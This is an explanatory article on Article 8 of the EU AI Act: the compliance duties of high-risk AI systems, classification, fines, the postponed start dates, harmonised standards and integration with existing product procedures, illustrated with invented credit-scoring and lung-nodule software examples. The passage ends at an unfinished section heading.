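# Article 8 of the EU AI Act: the duty of high-risk AI systems to meet the requirements

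## What Article 8 requires, of whom and from when

Article 8 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, obliges high-risk AI systems to meet a set of technical and organisational requirements. Articles 9 to 15 set out these requirements, which cover such things as training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. They are called the "Section 2 requirements" because they are in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and from 2 August 2028 for the rest.

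Article 8 has two paragraphs. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 8* page, the first requires high-risk AI systems to "comply with the requirements laid down in this Section". It also lists three factors that affect how to comply: the system's intended purpose (the use its provider has in mind for it), the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in AI (roughly, accepted good practice), and the risk management system required by Article 9. The second paragraph covers products that already have their own EU safety law, such as lifts or medical devices. If such a product contains AI, its provider must make it "fully compliant with all applicable requirements", but may include the AI Act's testing and paperwork in the procedures that the product law already requires.

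Neither paragraph of Article 8 sets a technical threshold, such as a minimum level of accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure either.

### The product-safety method

EU law on toys, lifts and medical devices follows a common method, and the AI Act applies it to software. Legislators write the requirements, and the provider must show that the system meets them. The provider is the person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It shows compliance through a conformity assessment, which must come before the system goes on the market or into service, under point (f) of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*. The provider also draws up an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. A product covered by several laws must satisfy all of them before sale, according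 to a recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a law firm's copy of this part of the Act.

The type of system determines who assesses it. For most AI in regulated products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the EU safety legislation for that kind of product, and the assessment also covers the Section 2 requirements. This often involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, recital 43 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) indicates that notified bodies currently have a role only with biometric systems. Providers of other systems in this category assess the systems themselves.

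It is hard to prove that a system meets such general requirements without more concrete criteria to test it against. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written by standards bodies at the Commission's request, provide those criteria. Once a standard's reference is published in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

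The standards for the AI Act are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, published in October 2026, covers quality management, which falls under Article 17, outside Section 2. The rest were still in development that month, so providers were preparing for Articles 9 to 15 without a finished harmonised standard written for those articles.

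### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 8 applies to a system only once Article 6 classifies it as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out the two ways this can happen.

The first route, Article 6(1), covers an AI system that is a safety component of a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment. In its summary of draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission gives the example of a lift in which an AI system times the closing of the doors and detects obstacles. The Section 2 requirements apply directly only to products in Section A of Annex I, which includes lifts but no longer includes machinery, which moved to Section B in 2026.

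The second route, Article 6(2), depends on the system's use, whether or not a regulated product is involved. Annex III lists the uses, which include remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in camera footage against a database). A provider can exempt a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement before release and register the system. Systems that profile individuals never qualify for the exemption.

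On the product route, classification often depends on whether the AI is a "safety component", a term that the 2026 amending regulation narrowed. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The old definition in Article 3(14) did not explain "safety function". Now a component has a safety function only if its provider means it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that serves solely non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The product route also requires that the product need third-party assessment. Under Article 6(1c), a product no longer meets this condition if it needs the assessment solely because of, for example, radio interference that does not harm anyone's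 health.

The narrowing is limited, because Article 6(1b) confirms that a system whose malfunction would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if Article 6(1a) would otherwise exclude it. The lift-door system is therefore still a safety component, even if its provider intends only efficient operation, because a fault could injure a passenger. An AI system that recommends music in a connected toy neither serves a safety function nor endangers health and safety if it malfunctions, and the Commission puts it outside the definition.

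These examples come from guidelines that are still in draft. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in Article 6(5). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even a final version will not be binding, and the general part of the package, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

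### What Articles 9 to 15 demand

Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the consolidated text of the seven articles. In short:

- Article 9 (risk management): the provider runs a continuous process, over the system's whole life, to identify, evaluate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- Article 10 (data): training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must look for harmful bias and counter it.
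- Article 11 (technical documentation): before release the provider writes a file that demonstrates compliance, and afterwards keeps it up to date.
- Article 12 (record-keeping): the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 13 (transparency): deployers, the people or organisations that use the system in their work, receive instructions that let them interpret its output and know its limits.
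- Article 14 (human oversight): people must be able to supervise the system while it is in use, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity): the system must reach an appropriate level of all three and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle.

Some systems must meet stricter versions of these requirements. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) forbids the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law may lift that rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The system's logs must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

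### Who answers for a breach

Article 8(1) is worded as a requirement on the AI system, which cannot itself owe a legal duty. Article 16(a) places that duty on providers, who must ensure that their high-risk systems comply with Section 2. If a national authority makes a reasoned request under Article 16(k), the provider must also demonstrate the system's conformity.

The fine also depends on Article 16. Article 99(4), as Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces it, lists provisions whose breach can lead to a fine, including Article 16 but not Article 8 or any of Articles 9 to 15. If a provider trains a system on data that leave out a group of people on whom deployers will use it, the system may fall short of Article 10 and therefore of Article 8(1), but any fine would be for the provider's own breach of Article 16(a). A fine doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, though damage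 can affect its size, as can the gravity and duration of the breach, negligence and cooperation with the authorities.

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000. The 2026 amending regulation extended this treatment to small mid-caps, firms that have just outgrown the SME category. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €3 million.

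The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, has exclusive competence over certain systems, including many that run on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group as the system. Under the new Article 75c(4), it can fine an operator of these systems for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, including those that Article 99(4) leaves out. As worded, this covers Article 8 itself, so the AI Office would not need to rely on Article 16 to fine an operator for infringing it.

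### When the duty starts

In the original timetable, which the European Commission was still giving in 2025, the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. The 2026 amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those dates, postponed both. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, a year later than planned.

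Recitals 2 and 40 of the European Union's amending regulation give the reasons for the delay. Standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Legislators concluded that keeping the old date would raise compliance costs by more than they could justify. The text fixes the new dates and has no provision for moving them if the standards are late again. Recital 40 only calls on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time.

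Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Under Recital 39, the system's date is when the first unit of the same type and model lawfully went on the market or into service. If a company sells one unit of a face-matching system in November 2027, it can go on selling identical units in 2029 without meeting the Section 2 requirements. Once it significantly changes the design, it must comply in full, including the conformity assessment.

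This gives providers a reason to release systems early and delay redesigning them. The text sets no end date for the arrangement, except for systems intended for use by public authorities. Providers and deployers of those systems must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

### How the wording came about

In the European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), Article 8 had two sentences. The first required high-risk systems to comply with the requirements of the chapter, and the second required providers to take account of the intended purpose and the risk management system. Today's first paragraph keeps both considerations and adds the state of the art, which the proposal mentioned in the next article, among the rules on risk management. The paragraph on regulated products was also added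 later.

Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024), a law firm's edition of the negotiated text, shows roughly where the additions came from. It labels provisions by the institution whose negotiating position supplied the wording. The first paragraph, which now refers to the state of the art, is labelled "Council Mandate", so the member states' version prevailed there. The paragraph on products, then numbered 8(2a), is labelled "EP Mandate", for the European Parliament. The institution that supplied the wording did not necessarily have the idea first. Parliament was also interested in the state of the art and proposed a definition of the term in its June 2023 amendments, but the final Act does not include that definition.

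Between January 2024 and publication that July, Article 8 changed only in numbering and minor wording. The 2026 amending regulation rewrote the definition of a safety component and the timetable but did not amend Article 8.

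## How intended purpose, the state of the art and risk management set the level required

Many of the Section 2 requirements have no fixed level. In the consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces, training data must be "sufficiently representative", a system must be "sufficiently transparent" and its accuracy must be "appropriate". These words apply to software that ranks job applicants and software that times lift doors, and no single figure would suit both. Under Article 8(1), the level required of a particular system depends on its intended purpose, the state of the art and risk management.

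These factors matter less where a requirement is worded precisely. Article 11, for example, requires technical documentation to contain at least the elements listed in Annex IV, whatever the system is for.

### Whether the factors can excuse a requirement

The text of Article 8(1) gives little support for exempting a high-risk system from a requirement because its purpose is modest. It states that high-risk systems "shall comply" with the requirements, and the phrase "taking into account" describes how they are to do so. Legislators wrote out the exceptions they wanted. Under Article 10(6), a system developed without training on data has to meet the data rules only for its testing data. Article 11(1) lets small firms document their systems on a simplified form. Neither provision would be needed if Article 8(1) already allowed providers to drop whatever seemed excessive.

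The best argument for more leeway is proportionality. Caballero Cuevas (2025) makes this argument in *The principles for interpreting the requirements for high-risk AI systems*, a commentary for a banking law centre. He reads recital 64 of the Act to mean that a provider's measures should reflect the context in which the system operates and be proportionate to the Act's objectives. He concludes that proportionality should guide any examination of compliance, which gives the Act "relative" flexibility.

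Providers have flexibility in the measures they take, but they must still meet each requirement. Under Article 12, for example, every high-risk system must be able to log events automatically, but the logs need only make its functioning traceable to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose". The provider of a simple exam-marking tool can therefore record less than the provider of a system that controls part of a power grid, but it cannot sell a tool that keeps no logs. No court has confirmed this reading, because the duty does not apply yet.

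### What the intended purpose fixes

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for this purpose is what the provider has written in the instructions, the technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". If the manual limits a system to sorting loan applications for a human to review, but the brochure promises automatic refusals, the provider will struggle to defend the narrower purpose.

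The intended purpose has its most detailed effects on the data requirements in Article 10. The data must be complete "in view of the intended purpose" and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom deployers will use the system. As far as the purpose requires, the data must also reflect the particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the risks of using the system as intended and test it against limits that suit that use. It must also consider whether the system, given its purpose, is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the purpose, so that deployers know what the provider designed and tested the system to do.

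Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not mention the intended purpose. Under Article 8(1), what is appropriate must be judged in light of that purpose. An error rate that is tolerable in a system that suggests training courses to employees may be far too high in one that helps to decide whom to dismiss.

### The dispute over misuse

Deployers do not always use a system as its provider intended. A landlord, for example, might choose tenants with a credit score designed for lenders. Lawyers have asked whether the intended purpose includes such misuse if the provider could reasonably foresee it. Caballero Cuevas thinks it does not, and cites a commentary by Schneeberger and others in support. He argues that a provider has limited control over what third parties do with its system. In his view, how a provider implements the requirements depends on the intended purpose,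 not on possible misuse.

The wording of Article 9 supports him on the definition. Article 9(2)(b) requires the provider to evaluate the risks of using the system for its intended purpose "and under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". The quoted words would be redundant if the intended purpose already included misuse.

His broader conclusion is harder to accept, because several requirements deal with misuse directly. Besides Article 9(2)(b), Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable misuse that may create risks, and Article 14 makes preventing or minimising those risks an aim of human oversight. Under Article 8(1), the provider must also take its risk management system into account when meeting the other requirements, so what it learns about misuse can affect them too.

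A provider would have a weak case for claiming that it must evaluate the risks of misuse but need not act on them. The claim would rest on a gap in Article 9(2)(d), which requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), and point (a) mentions only the intended purpose. But Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2, as far as is technically feasible.

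The provider of the credit score needs to consider what happens if landlords get hold of the score, warn lenders about that use in the instructions and reduce the risk through design where it can. It does not need training data about tenants or an error limit for predicting unpaid rent.

### What counts as the state of the art

The Act does not define "state of the art". The closest thing to an official definition is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which renewed the request to CEN and CENELEC for standards. It describes the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, "based on the relevant consolidated findings of science, technology and experience", that is accepted as good practice. The decision is addressed to the two standards bodies, so the definition does not bind providers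 or courts. Caballero Cuevas still uses the same wording, from a draft of the request, to interpret Article 8.

According to the request, the state of the art "does not necessarily imply" the latest research, if that research is still experimental or the technology is immature. Caballero Cuevas would leave such research out altogether. The request gives no reason for its position, but a technique that has worked in one paper may fail on other data, and an assessor would have no settled way to check whether a provider had applied it properly. The level required of providers would also change with every new publication.

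The state of the art also sets a minimum, so a provider cannot justify a testing method that the field has abandoned by saying its engineers have always used it.

Good practice also changes while a system is in use. Suppose a new method of detecting bias becomes routine two years after a provider sold its system. Articles 8 to 15 do not expressly require the provider to upgrade every system it has already sold, but Article 9 requires it to review its risk management regularly over the whole lifecycle, partly using data from monitoring the system after sale. If the new method reveals a bias that the old tests missed, the provider must evaluate that risk, and will find it hard to call it acceptable when a well-known remedy exists. The case for an upgrade is much weaker if the method reveals nothing new. Caballero Cuevas argues that the requirements should evolve with the technology, which fits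 the duty of review but does not settle how much a provider must do for systems already in use.

### Risk management as a requirement and a factor

Article 9 requires the provider to have a risk management system, and Article 8(1) requires the provider to use it in meeting the other requirements. This second duty matters most where those requirements depend on risk. Under Article 14, human oversight must be commensurate with the AI system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 15, cybersecurity measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A provider can't decide how much oversight or security is enough until it has done the analysis under Article 9.

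The analysis also has to cover conflicts between requirements. For example, a detailed explanation of how a fraud detector reached its result helps the bank employee who reviews it, but may also help fraudsters avoid detection. Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how the requirements interact and find an appropriate balance.

Article 9(5) sets an order for dealing with risks. The provider first removes or reduces them through design, as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who decides this. The provider has to judge first, but an authority or a notified body that examines the file may disagree.

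Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. These include a scoring model's tendency to misjudge young borrowers, but not a bank's decision to charge them higher interest.

### A credit-scoring system, with invented numbers

Credit scoring, a high-risk use, shows how the factors work together. All figures in this example are invented. A provider designs a system to help lenders in one country assess consumer loan applications from adults of any age. Its main concern is that the system will rate reliable people as bad risks and lenders will refuse them loans. Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the provider sets its limits before it tests. The system may wrongly rate as bad risks at most 8% of reliable borrowers overall, and at most 10% in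 any age group.

The provider then runs the system on the past applications of 10,000 people who repaid their loans:

| Age group | People who repaid | Wrongly marked as bad risks | Error rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 10% |
| 26–64 | 7,000 | 420 | 6% | 10% |
| 65 and over | 2,000 | 140 | 7% | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 710 | 7.1% | 8% |

The system passes overall but fails for the youngest group, which is too small to have much effect on the average. The Act does not prescribe either limit or expressly require a separate limit for each age group. But a provider that set only the overall limit would still have to deal with the 15%. Young adults are within the intended purpose, Article 10 requires the provider to look for biases that may harm people's rights, and Article 13 requires the instructions to give the system's performance for specific groups where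 appropriate.

Raising the limit to 15% after seeing the result would defeat the point of setting it in advance. The provider could instead restrict the intended purpose to applicants over 25, as long as it changed the instructions, sales material and technical documentation to match. But some lenders would probably still score 22-year-olds, and the provider would have to treat that as foreseeable misuse.

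Suppose the provider keeps the intended purpose and retrains the system with more data on young borrowers. It has to test all the groups again, because retraining can make the results worse for some of them. The error rate falls to 9% for the youngest group (90 people wrongly marked) and rises to 6.5% for the middle group (455) and 7.5% for the oldest (150). The total is 695 people, or just under 7%, and the system meets every limit.

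A year later the provider starts selling the same system to lenders in a second country. The provider now promises a wider use in its sales material, which widens the intended purpose even though the software has not changed. It must reassess the risks, check whether its data suit the new country, where people may have different kinds of jobs and debts, and repeat the error tests there, overall and by age group. It keeps the overall limit of 8%, and the system fails the test because it wrongly marks 400 of 4,000 reliable borrowers in the second country, or 10%. If the provider had pooled the two countries, it would have missed the problem, because it would have counted 1,095 errors among 14,000 people, a rate of 7.8%.

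The accuracy tests from the first country remain valid as long as the model stays the same. The logging and security tests also remain valid if the new lenders connect to the system in the same way. Once the provider retrains the model to fix the second country's results, it has to repeat the first country's accuracy tests as well.

### What a harmonised standard adds

In this example the provider chose its own limits, and an authority could later find them too lax. A harmonised standard reduces that uncertainty because it records what a committee of experts has agreed is good practice. The Commission has requested standards that reflect the state of the art and include, where applicable, test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". The standards on accuracy must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics and levels. The Commission asked for metrics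 specific to certain kinds of system only "where justified", so a credit-scoring provider may get a method for choosing its error limit but still have to set the number itself.

Each standard must have an annex, called Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the requirements they cover. The presumption of conformity extends only as far as that coverage. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission reviews a standard's substance before listing it. If a listed standard turns out not to satisfy the requirements fully, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the listing.

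Following a standard is voluntary. Articles 9 to 15 bind the provider, and a standard is one way of showing that it has met them. A provider may use another method, but then it has no presumption of conformity and must prove in its own documentation that the method is good enough.

### Which standards exist

EN 18286:2026, the quality management standard, is still the only standard listed for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

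The quality management standard serves Article 17 but may also cover part of Article 11, on technical documentation. The Commission did not request a separate standard on technical documentation and asked CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the others, particularly this one. Any presumption of conformity with Article 11 would depend on which requirements the standard's Annex Z lists as covered.

The other standards were at various stages in the summer, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026):

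| Draft | Subject | Related article | Status on 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | 10 | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Public consultation until 20 August |
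| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Public consultation until 30 July |

After a consultation, the committee has to work through the comments and put the text to a vote before publication. The Commission then reviews it. EN 18286 took almost three months to go from publication to listing. The other drafts could still be ready before December 2027, but there is little room for another long delay. The Commission's request, as adopted in 2025, expires on 28 February 2027.

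### Who decides what is good practice

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts these standards, and most of its experts are unknown to the public. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, arguing that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

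In its reply to the inquiry, the European Commission called standardisation a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. It accepted that it must monitor the process and check the results, but said it has no power to interfere in the technical content if the standards meet the legal requirements. Seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, but when the campaign group asked for agendas and minutes, the responsible department said it does not receive them directly.

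In a letter during the inquiry, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards. The court has not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, also made suggestions for more openness, which her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised two days later. The Commission does not appear to have responded by early December.

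The complaint matters for Article 8 because a listed standard will be strong evidence of what is "generally acknowledged". If one kind of company has too much influence on the committee, its usual practice could become the measure for everyone else. Outsiders can't easily check for that without knowing who took part.

### Guidance from the Commission

The Commission also planned to develop guidelines in 2026 on the practical application of the high-risk requirements, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft guidelines on classification leave compliance to later guidance. No guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

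## How AI Act testing and documents fit into existing product procedures

A company that makes medical software already keeps a risk file, technical documentation and a quality management system, because medical device law requires them. The AI Act requires similar things for high-risk systems. Under Article 8(2), the company can add the AI Act's tests and documents to its existing ones instead of creating a separate set.

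Article 8(2) applies to products that contain an AI system and must meet the requirements of both the AI Act and a law listed in Section A of Annex I. Those laws cover toys, lifts and medical devices, among other products. Article 8(2) does not apply to the credit-scoring system in the earlier example, because no Section A law covers it.

### Merging procedures without waiving requirements

Under the European Commission's consolidated text, providers can integrate only testing and reporting processes, information and documentation into existing product procedures, so the product must still meet every applicable requirement. A lift manufacturer can use its existing door tests to help show that an AI door controller is accurate and robust. But if the lift procedures don't require the controller to log events, the manufacturer must add logging to satisfy Article 12.

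Article 8(2) has no rule that treats compliance with another law as compliance with the AI Act. Legislators wrote such rules explicitly in other articles. Under Article 17(4), as shown on the European Commission's *Article 17* page, a bank that follows the governance rules in financial services law meets most of the AI Act's quality management duty. The 2026 amending regulation added a similar rule in Article 42(3). A high-risk system that satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The Commission can limit some requirements for regulated products under Article 2(13), but only through a separate legal act.

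### How much choice is left

Four other provisions put Article 8(2) into practice, and two of them are mandatory:

| Provision | Subject | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(10) | Risk management | The AI Act's steps "may be part of, or combined with" existing procedures |
| Article 11(2) | Technical documentation | "a single set of technical documentation shall be drawn up" |
| Article 17(3) | Quality management | Providers "may include" the AI Act's elements in their existing system |
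| Article 43(3) | Conformity assessment | The provider "shall follow" the procedure in the product law |

Article 17(3) is necessary because quality management is not one of the Section 2 requirements, and the choice in Article 8(2) covers only those.

A provider therefore has less choice than Article 8(2) suggests. It cannot keep separate technical files for the product law and the AI Act, or opt for a separate AI Act assessment. Article 8(2) seems to conflict with Article 11(2) because it lists documentation among the things a provider may choose to integrate. The most likely reading is that Article 11(2), as the more specific rule, governs the technical file, while the provider decides where to keep other documents, such as test procedures and internal reports. Recital 37 of the European Union's amending regulation fits this reading, because it names Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) as provisions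 that allow integration and does not mention the two that require it.

The remaining choice is mostly how a company organises its own work. A company that sells both medical and recruitment software can run one AI risk process for all its products, separate from its device procedures, but it must still put the required information about the medical product's risks into the single technical file, where the same assessor can examine it. A company that makes only medical devices would gain little from a separate process. The Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, which both consist of representatives of the member states, jointly endorsed guidance that "strongly encouraged" device manufacturers to integrate AI Act testing and documents into their existing procedures (MDCG, 2025).

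### One assessment under the product law

The 2026 amending regulation rewrote Article 43(3), which makes the Section 2 requirements part of the assessment under the product law. The paragraph now states expressly that this assessment also covers the AI Act's quality management system. According to the European Commission's *Annex 7* page, the provider must submit documentation on every aspect listed in Article 17, and the approved quality management system remains under surveillance. Recital 18 calls the change a technical correction, but the change adds to the assessor's task because the old paragraph referred only to the points of Annex VII on technical documentation.

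Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. For a product with high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also followed harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Section 2 requirements. The Commission can adopt common specifications where standards are lacking.

Suppose a toy manufacturer with this option builds a high-risk AI system into a toy. If listed standards cover only six of the seven articles from 9 to 15, the manufacturer needs a notified body even if it follows all those standards. Only the quality management standard has been listed so far, so no manufacturer can yet meet the condition through standards.

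The better reading of Article 43(3) is that adding AI to a product does not close the self-assessment option, but the manufacturer needs standards for both the product law and the AI Act to use it. Two other sentences in Article 43(3) seem to relax this condition. One provides that high-risk classification "does not affect the choice" of procedure, and the other that a manufacturer does not have to choose third-party assessment "only because" its product includes a high-risk AI system as a safety component. But if these sentences allowed a manufacturer without suitable standards to assess its own product, the condition would have no effect. That reading also fits badly with recital 20, which describes manufacturers relying on harmonised standards to comply with both laws.

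### Which notified bodies can assess AI

A notified body normally needs a designation under the AI Act before it can assess AI systems. Article 43(3) makes an exception for bodies already notified under a Section A law. They can assess the Section 2 requirements if the earlier notification procedure covered certain Article 31 criteria on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

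It is unclear whether the power continues after that date. Recital 18 describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duty starts for AI in regulated products. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power. A body that applied on time could argue that it may continue while the authorities consider its application. If that argument fails and designations are slow, manufacturers could be short of assessors just before August 2028.

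Article 28(8) is meant to speed up designation. A body that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one assessment, but only if the product law provides for this. A body that covers several Section A laws needs to apply only once for the AI Act. A body's designation must also match the technology, and the new Annex XIV has separate codes for different types, including machine-learning systems that process images, systems that process text, and generative AI.

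### Products that are also in Annex III

Some products are high-risk by both routes. MDCG gives the example of an emergency triage system that qualifies as a medical device. The amended Article 43(3) requires the provider of such a system to follow the procedure in the product law, as MDCG had already advised.

This settles the procedure but not the starting date, because there is no express rule on whether the Annex I or the Annex III date applies to such a system. MDCG's view that "Annex I alone should prevail" supports the later date, in August 2028, but MDCG was answering a question about assessment procedures, before the dates changed. A cautious provider would prepare for the earlier date, in December 2027.

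### An example: software that flags lung nodules

Suppose a company sells software that marks suspected lung nodules on CT scans for a radiologist to review. The software is itself a medical device, in this example in class IIb under the Medical Device Regulation, which sorts devices by risk from class I to class III. A notified body must therefore assess it, which makes it a high-risk AI system. The AI Act does not move it into a higher device class.

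The joint guidance is the most detailed official help for such a company, but it is not binding and is partly out of date. It gives August 2027 as the starting date. It also treats each unit sold as a separate placing on the market, whereas recital 39 of the amending regulation counts from the first unit of a type and model. No later version seems to have appeared. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide for device manufacturers, still marked the June 2025 text as current in August 2026.

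The company can reuse much of what it has:

| Article | Existing device file | What the company must add or check | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Risk management file | Risks to fundamental rights, risks from biased data, effects on vulnerable groups | Notified body, in the quality audit and file review |
| 10: data | Clinical evaluation and study protocols | Origin, labelling and gaps of the training, validation and testing scans; search for bias | Notified body, in the quality audit and file review |
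| 11: technical documentation | Device technical documentation | All elements of Annex IV, in the same file | Notified body, in the file review |
| 12: record-keeping | Device identification and surveillance records | Automatic event logs in the software | Notified body, in the file review |
| 13: transparency | Instructions for use | Accuracy figures, known limits, help with interpreting the marks and the logs | Notified body, in the file review |
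| 14: human oversight | Usability tests and risk controls | Means to override the software, measures against over-reliance | Notified body, in the file review |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Software validation and security file | Resilience to errors, protection against manipulated training data or scans | Notified body, in the file review |

The data requirements probably need the most new work. A clinical study measures how well the finished software finds nodules in patients, but Article 10 also covers the scans used to train it, including where they came from and how people labelled them. If all the training scans came from two hospitals, the company must examine whether they represent the intended patients, even if the clinical study went well. One study can provide the testing data for both laws. MDCG already expects device studies to represent patients by characteristics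 such as age, sex and ethnicity, and to identify groups for which the software performs worse.

A button for dismissing false marks is not enough for human oversight, because a radiologist who trusts the software may look less carefully at the parts of a scan it has left unmarked. Article 14 requires the provider to enable users to remain aware of this tendency, which it calls "automation bias". Device law already requires the company to reduce the risk of use errors, so it could extend its usability tests to measure how often radiologists miss nodules the software has not marked.

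Existing files are of limited help with record-keeping. Device law makes it possible to trace a product through the supply chain, while Article 12 concerns what the software did while in use. For example, a record that a hospital received version 3.1 doesn't show when the software malfunctioned. The cybersecurity shortcut in Article 42(3) doesn't help with medical devices, because they are outside the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act.

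The company also has to extend its quality management system. According to MDCG, the AI Act requires this system to cover at least thirteen aspects, and the company must add matters such as data governance and human oversight where appropriate. The company can use the listed standard, EN 18286, to do this. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a note by the law firm CMS on the draft version, describes the standard as turning Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit.

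One notified body then audits the quality system and reviews technical documentation, but it might not review the file for this product before certification. For class IIb, device law requires a review of at least one representative device in each generic group, and the MDCG applies the same sampling rules to AI. If the company has four class IIb imaging programs in one group, the notified body may examine only one program's documentation before issuing the certificate. That saves work, but an error in the nodule software's training data could go unnoticed if the notified body picked another program.

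The company may also add the AI Act's requirements for monitoring after sale to its existing surveillance plan if the result gives equivalent protection. According to MDCG, the main new requirement is to look for interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Under recital 41 of the amending regulation, the Commission should publish guidance by 2 September 2027, including a voluntary template for the AI Act's monitoring plan.

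If the software keeps learning after sale, the company can describe the planned changes in the technical documentation and have the notified body assess them during the initial conformity assessment. In MDCG's view, those changes then do not require a new assessment under either law. The AI Act requires a new assessment for any unplanned change that affects compliance with the Section 2 requirements.

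### The complaint about double work

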